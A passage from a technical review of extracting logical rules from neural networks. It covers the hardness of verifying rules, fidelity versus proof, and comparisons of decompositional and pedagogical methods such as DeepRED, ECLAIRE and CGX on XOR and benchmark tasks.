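Putting a recognisable feature in the conclusion only partly solves this, since someone has to choose and label the features in advance, and the network may group its inputs in ways nobody thought to label. Formica and colleagues tested every group of two to four digits. The best rule for "1 or 6" matched 94% of those digits, while the best rule for "6 or 9" matched 88%, even though 6 and 9 look more alike.

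Rules about hidden units are better suited to tasks where software applies them than to tasks where a person has to understand them. Prophecy can monitor a network in use and mark each prediction as probably correct, probably incorrect or uncertain. The monitoring software can check the rules directly against the activations, so nobody has to work out what the activations mean.

### How hard it is to check a rule

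Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, studies how hard it is to verify extracted rules in general. The paper says that, to the author's knowledge, nobody had attempted this before, which overlooks Prophecy. Prophecy tries to prove particular rules, however, while Wurm asks how difficult the problem can get, and considers three questions:

- Does a given rule hold for a given network on every possible input?
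- Is a set of rules consistent, meaning that some network could obey all of them?
- Is a set of rules exhaustive, meaning that it allows at most one output for each input?

For networks of rectified linear units, the first question is co-NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a counterexample to a false rule, but a true rule may have no short proof, and every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. The result holds for ordinary threshold rules, rules about weighted sums of inputs, and M-of-N rules. It also holds for networks whose inputs and units are all binary, so making a network binary does not make its rules easy to verify.

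To prove this, Wurm turns any logical formula of a standard type into a network whose output reaches 1 only if some choice of true and false values satisfies the formula. The rule "IF every input is between 0 and 1 THEN the output is below 1" then holds exactly when the formula can't be satisfied. A fast way to check rules would therefore also be a fast way to decide whether a formula can be satisfied, which is a famously hard problem in logic.

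The difficulty comes from the number of on-off patterns. Once we fix which rectified linear units are on, only linear arithmetic remains, and a computer can quickly check whether that pattern contains a counterexample. But 30 units have about a billion patterns. Solvers can rule out many at a time, which is why some proofs take seconds, though no solver is known to do this for every network.

The second and third questions are at least as hard for threshold rules. Many extracted rule sets would fail the consistency test anyway if we treated every rule as a statement about the network. For example, ECLAIRE's rules can contradict one another, and ECLAIRE resolves the conflicts by voting.

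Wurm also proves that no finite, consistent set of such rules can determine the numerical output of a network of rectified linear units, unless that output is constant. One can always shift the function slightly inside a region where the rules don't distinguish between inputs. The argument concerns exact output values, so it does not rule out a perfect set of rules for the predicted class.

### Proof and fidelity

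Fidelity is measured on a sample. If the rules and the network agree on all of 1,000 randomly chosen test inputs, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than 0.3% of inputs from the same source. This bound doesn't apply to inputs from elsewhere, such as scans from a new machine. A proof must cover every input in a stated region, including inputs that never occur in practice, so a single counterexample makes it impossible, even if that counterexample is an image of pure noise. A rule set can therefore have 99% fidelity even if none of its rules is true in Wurm's sense.

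If every rule in a chain is proved, the final rule about the inputs is also true, however many layers it passes through. Suppose a = σ(2c + d − 1.2), and take the rule "IF c > 0.7 AND d > 0.4 THEN a > 0.5". Whenever the premise holds, the sum is above 1.4 + 0.4 − 1.2 = 0.6, so a > 0.5. Checking one unit against the layer below takes only this arithmetic. Gopinath and colleagues also chain proofs, splitting a hard one in two, from the inputs to a hidden layer and from there to the output.

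Proved rules, however, leave gaps. In the earlier example of x₁ + x₂ > 1, a staircase with four strips was wrong on 6.25% of inputs. Rules that are never wrong must stay entirely above the diagonal, so with the same four strips they miss 12.5% of inputs, a quarter of those where the condition holds. These gaps can add up across layers, as errors do, but the user can see which inputs no rule covers.

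## Comparison with rules learned from the network's outputs alone

A pedagogical method makes only one approximation, however many layers the network has. Decompositional methods make at least two and take longer, so they are worth using only if the hidden layers provide something the outputs do not.

Shams and colleagues suggest two such advantages. A trained network filters out noise in the data, and each layer combines features from the previous one into more useful ones. Rules learned from the outputs alone also benefit from the first advantage, because the network's predictions already reflect this filtering. The second could matter a great deal if the hidden layers split a hard problem into easy parts.

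### Eight-input XOR

The strongest evidence for decomposition is DeepRED's result on XOR with eight binary inputs, where the class is 1 if an odd number of inputs are 1. Zilke and colleagues gave DeepRED 150 of the 256 possible input combinations, and its rules matched their hand-built network on the other 106 as well. C4.5, trained on the network's predictions for the same 150 combinations, never did better than chance.

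C4.5 fails because no single input predicts the class. Half of the input combinations with x₁ = 1 belong to class 1, as do half of those with x₁ = 0, so splitting on x₁ gives no information gain. The same is true of any condition on seven or fewer inputs. A leaf that fixes seven inputs covers two combinations, which differ only in the eighth input and belong to opposite classes. If only one of them is in the training data, the tree mislabels the other. This probably explains why González and colleagues found that C4.5 became less accurate on unseen combinations as they gave it more training data.

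The hand-built network never combines more than two values at once. Zilke describes it as computing the XOR of x₁ and x₂, of x₃ and x₄, and so on, then combining the four results in pairs, and finally combining the last two. Each small XOR takes two layers. For x₁ and x₂, one unit in the first hidden layer switches on if both inputs are 1, and another switches on if both are 0. A unit in the second hidden layer switches on if neither of those is on. Each unit therefore computes an AND of two conditions, which a tree with two splits can describe exactly, so the trees need not introduce any errors that could accumulate across the five hidden layers.

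This structure also reduces the number of examples needed. For DeepRED, the data only has to include all four combinations of each unit's two inputs. For XOR with four inputs, Zilke and colleagues show that four examples can be enough: 0011, 1101, 1000 and 0110. The first two digits take all four possible values, and so do the last two. The XORs of the two pairs are (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are again all four combinations. C4.5 would need all 16 possible examples.

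However, Zilke built the solution into the network by hand. González and colleagues failed to repeat the result on trained networks. Most of the logic in those networks was between the inputs and the first hidden layer, so DeepRED had no series of small steps to follow.

The comparison also gave C4.5 only 150 of the 256 possible inputs, although the network could have labelled the other 106. TREPAN, a pedagogical algorithm that Craven and Shavlik developed in the 1990s, generates new inputs when a branch of its tree has too few examples and uses the network to label them. New inputs don't always help, and González and colleagues cite a comparison in which the version of TREPAN that generated none did best. But in this case, C4.5 could have extracted perfect rules too if the network had labelled all 256 inputs for it.

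Querying the network for the label of every input combination becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows, since 30 binary inputs have about a billion combinations. DeepRED's merged rules would be just as impractical, because XOR with 30 inputs needs over 500 million of them. The network's intermediate steps give a short description only if each layer's rules are left in terms of the previous layer.

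### Two artificial datasets

Zilke and colleagues also compared DeepRED with C4.5 on two trained networks, and each method did better on one of them. On artif-I, one of DeepRED's rule sets had a fidelity of about 93% with four rules and 12 terms, while a comparable result from C4.5 had a fidelity of about 92% with 35 rules and 265 terms.

In this dataset, x₁ is always 0, 0.5 or 1, and x₂ is a multiple of 0.25. An example belongs to class 2 if x₁ = x₂, if x₁ > x₂ and x₃ > 0.4, or if x₃ > x₄ > x₅ and x₂ > 0. Otherwise it belongs to class 1. DeepRED's four rules for class 1 were:

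1. IF x₁ ≤ 0 AND x₂ > 0 AND x₂ ≤ 0.5
2. IF x₁ ≤ 0.5 AND x₂ > 0.5
3. IF x₁ > 0 AND x₁ ≤ 0.5 AND x₂ ≤ 0.25 AND x₃ ≤ 0.38
4. IF x₁ > 0.5 AND x₂ ≤ 0.75 AND x₃ ≤ 0.38

The condition x₁ > 0 in rule 4 of Zilke's thesis is probably a misprint. It would make rule 3 redundant, but Zilke reports that removing any rule lowers fidelity by at least four percentage points.

Rules 1 and 2 cover every case in which x₁ < x₂, and rules 3 and 4 cover the cases in which x₁ > x₂ and x₃ is low. Together they capture the first two conditions for class 2 almost perfectly but not the third, which accounts for nearly all of the missing 7%. They could not capture the third condition because input pruning had removed x₄ and x₅ before the extraction began.

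C4.5 had to work with all five inputs and probably used many of its 265 terms to approximate x₃ > x₄ > x₅. Zilke never combined C4.5 with input pruning, although the pruning step doesn't use the hidden layers. C4.5 might have found the same four rules if it had been given only x₁, x₂ and x₃. DeepRED's advantage on artif-I may therefore come from pruning rather than decomposition.

On artif-II, C4.5's rules were shorter and much more faithful than DeepRED's. A tree can express this dataset's short threshold rules directly. DeepRED probably did worse because the network encodes those thresholds as weighted sums, which DeepRED must approximate with thresholds again.

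### ECLAIRE against PedC5.0

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE with the pedagogical PedC5.0 on six tasks:

| Task | PedC5.0 fidelity | ECLAIRE fidelity | Difference (points) | PedC5.0 rules | ECLAIRE rules | PedC5.0 time (s) | ECLAIRE time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, ten features | 53.0% | 91.4% | +38.4 | 1 | 87 | 0.2 | 4 |
| ER-positive or ER-negative | 93.0% | 94.7% | +1.7 | 22 | 48 | 21 | 61 |
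| Ductal or lobular | 89.3% | 89.4% | +0.1 | 13 | 30 | 17 | 54 |
| MAGIC | 85.4% | 87.4% | +2.0 | 58 | 396 | 3 | 58 |
| MiniBooNE | 94.1% | 94.6% | +0.5 | 151 | 1,485 | 87 | 2,931 |
| Letters | 60.3% | 55.7% | −4.6 | 468 | 1,219 | 5 | 473 |

Except on XOR, using the hidden layers made little difference. The gain on MAGIC is smaller than the standard deviation of PedC5.0's fidelity across splits of the data, which was 2.5 points. The gain on the ER task is more convincing, with standard deviations of 1.2 points for PedC5.0 and 0.2 for ECLAIRE. On MiniBooNE, ECLAIRE needed ten times as many rules as PedC5.0 and took 34 times as long to gain half a point.

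Some of these gains may come from ECLAIRE's voting, because a vote among several rule sets often does better than a single rule set, even if all of them were learned from the same features. A fairer comparison would use a pool of C5.0 rule sets, each learned from a different sample of the inputs and the network's predictions, but Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues did not test one.

The results on Letters suggest that the hidden layers are more useful as a supplement to the inputs than as a replacement for them. ECLAIRE*, which also learns rules directly from the inputs, beat both ordinary ECLAIRE and the pedagogical rules by at least 3.5 points, whether the rule learner was C5.0 or CART. This is probably because the rules from the two sources make different mistakes, although ECLAIRE* also combines votes from more rules.

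### The choice of rule learner

On Letters, switching from C5.0 to CART raised the fidelity of the pedagogical rules by about 25 points, far more than using the hidden layers did. The XOR result also depends on the rule learner. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues predicted that pedagogical methods would do badly on XOR, because a network's hidden layers act as a kind of extra training data. PedC5.0 did fail to find any rules, but CGX-ped, which also ignores the hidden layers, reached 92.4% with an average of 3.6 rules, while ECLAIRE reached 91.4% with 87.

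C5.0 picks one term at a time, so it fails here for the same reason C4.5 failed on eight-input XOR. The winnowing option may have made this worse by discarding x₁ and x₂ before the tree was grown, since neither looks useful alone. CGX-ped's column generation scores whole conjunctions, so it can find "x₁ > 0.5 AND x₂ ≤ 0.5" even though neither term is informative alone. Its fixed list of thresholds may also have included one close to 0.5.

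Hemker and colleagues ran two other pedagogical rule learners, and they fit this explanation. RIPPER, which builds each rule greedily, failed on XOR. Bayesian Rule Sets, which searches for a good set of rules as a whole, succeeded. The table shows the fidelity of each method:

| Task | RIPPER | Bayesian Rule Sets | CGX-ped | CGX-dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 53.5% | 91.3% | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| MAGIC | 91.9% | 84.6% | 90.4% | 91.5% |
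| ER-positive or ER-negative | 86.5% | 90.9% | 93.7% | 94.7% |
| Ductal or lobular | 86.7% | 81.7% | 89.1% | 89.6% |
| FICO | 88.8% | 84.8% | 91.1% | 92.4% |

The three pedagogical methods differ from one another by more than six points on every task, while CGX-dec gains at most 1.3 points over CGX-ped by using the hidden layers. On MAGIC, RIPPER produced the most faithful rules, but it needed 152 of them, compared with about seven for CGX-dec.

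Hemker and colleagues also list a fidelity of 89.3% for pedagogical C5.0 on the ER task, which makes ECLAIRE's lead there look like 5.4 points. The 89.3% is probably a copying error, because the ECLAIRE paper gives 93.0% for that task and 89.3% for the ductal-lobular one.

In another comparison, on XOR, column generation was 81.1% accurate when it learned from the true labels and 96.7% accurate when it learned from the network's predictions. The true labels should have been easier to learn, because they follow four short rules exactly. The accuracy with the true labels had a standard deviation of 18.5 points, which suggests that the algorithm failed on some splits, not that a network's predictions are better to learn from.

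### Do hidden layers help more on harder tasks?

Hemker and colleagues conclude that decomposition is most useful on hard tasks, meaning those the network itself often gets wrong. CGX-dec gained nothing over CGX-ped on XOR, which the network had learned well. It gained the most, 1.3 points, on FICO, where the network was right just over 70% of the time.

Five tasks are too few to establish such a trend, and the three in between do not follow it closely. The gain was 1.0 point on the ER task and only 0.5 on the ductal-lobular task, although the second is usually harder for networks. FICO is also the only task where the gain clearly exceeds the variation between splits. The gains may be more consistent than that variation suggests, because CGX-dec starts from CGX-ped's rules each time, but Hemker and colleagues report only averages.

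The XOR result is also awkward for decomposition because CGX-ped's rules missed most of the network's own mistakes, yet CGX-dec found no rule worth adding. Those mistakes come from the network's weights and activations, so examining the hidden layers ought to have helped.

It is also unclear whether the gains on the other tasks depend on the hidden layers. CGX-dec might improve the rules just as much if it used the input features instead of the activations to find patterns in CGX-ped's mistakes, but Hemker and colleagues did not test this.

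A recent experiment compared outputs and internals more directly, though with formulas instead of threshold rules. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, to write formulas that imitate models trained on data from a large stroke trial. It could run code to get these models' predictions for any inputs. For two neural networks, they repeated the test with the weights available. The formulas reproduced 94.7% of the variation in the networks' outputs without the weights and 95.1% with them. Liu and Yang had reached a similar conclusion about simulated networks in *Computation, not weight access* (2026).

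This supports the pedagogical approach, but only for simple networks. The two networks had 25 inputs and at most two hidden layers of up to 32 units. They predicted outcomes no better than logistic regression did, so their hidden layers may have contained little structure to find.

### What the final rules explain

Supporters of decomposition also argue that its rules follow the network's own steps because they are derived through the hidden layers, while rules learned from the outputs only imitate the results. Hemker and colleagues write that decompositional methods "learn a closer representation of how the model makes a prediction". Geng and colleagues likewise credit decompositional methods with faithfulness and pedagogical ones with efficiency.

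One objection is that the finished rules contain no hidden units, so the reader sees only inputs and a class, as with pedagogical rules. On XOR, CGX-dec returned exactly the rules that CGX-ped had found. Identical rules describe the network equally well, whichever algorithm produced them.

Even rules with high fidelity may not describe how the network reaches its predictions. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) distinguishes external fidelity, which means making the same predictions, from internal fidelity, which means reaching them by the same process. DeepRED's rules for eight-input XOR match the network on every combination of inputs, but each of the 128 rules lists all eight inputs, and the rules don't show that the network processes the inputs in pairs.

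Rules can score well for external fidelity and still miss an important part of the network's behaviour. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear formula scored 0.92 for agreement with a network that predicts medical insurance costs, but it predicted the actual costs less accurately than the network did. The small part of the network's behaviour that the formula missed included much of what made the network useful.

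A better argument for layer-by-layer extraction is that anyone can check the intermediate rules against the activations, which isn't possible with rules learned from the outputs alone. González and colleagues note that DeepRED's intermediate rules for the hand-built XOR network reproduce its pairwise steps exactly. This argument favours leaving the rules chained, as Trieu and Son do, and it holds only if the intermediate rules are accurate. In the image networks studied in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, the hidden layers often had no rules that were both simple and accurate.

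Even accurate intermediate rules may not be the only possible account of how a network computes its output. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute two-input XOR perfectly. One can compute XOR from simpler steps in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or checking for each of the two input pairs with exactly one 1. The researchers enumerated the parts of the network that could compute XOR unaided and the logical steps that each unit might represent. Many parts computed XOR perfectly, and each allowed several interpretations.

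They also tested two algorithms for XOR by replacing some of the network's activations with those from another input and checking whether the output changed as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms predicted the results perfectly, and each fitted several different groups of units, so even a close examination of the hidden units did not identify a single explanation. A rule such as "IF h₂ > 0.5 THEN class 1" can still be true of the network's activations, but an accurate set of intermediate rules may be one of several equally good accounts of how the network reaches its answer.

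### Comparing feature rankings

Researchers often test internal fidelity by comparing how much the network and its imitation rely on each feature, as *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) explains. Hemker and colleagues call this feature alignment. Their score for how well the rules' ranking matches those from SHAP and LIME is the rank-biased overlap,

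(1 − p) × (A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + …),

where A₁ is the overlap between the top features of the two lists, A₂ is the share of features that their top twos have in common, and so on. The constant p lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller value puts more weight on the top of the lists. With p = 0.5, two lists that are identical except that their first two features are swapped score 0.5. If the second and third features are swapped instead, the score is 0.875.

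Hemker and colleagues report that CGX-dec leads ECLAIRE by 10–20% on this measure, which can reveal a problem that fidelity misses. If x₁ and x₂ always have the same value in the data, rules that use only x₁ could have perfect fidelity to a network that uses only x₂. But LIME changes the features separately, so it would rank x₂ first and expose the mismatch.

The score cannot show that rules follow the network's internal steps. LIME and the general-purpose version of SHAP use only a network's inputs and outputs, so two networks whose outputs always match would get the same rankings, apart from sampling noise, however differently their hidden layers worked. A ranking also omits thresholds and the direction of each feature's effect. For example, "IF income > 40 THEN approve" and "IF income > 40 THEN refuse" rely equally on income.

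The scores also don't show that using hidden layers improves alignment, because Hemker and colleagues compared CGX-dec only with ECLAIRE, not with CGX-ped. On XOR, CGX-dec and CGX-ped produce the same rules, so CGX-ped, which doesn't use the hidden layers, would outscore ECLAIRE by the same margin.
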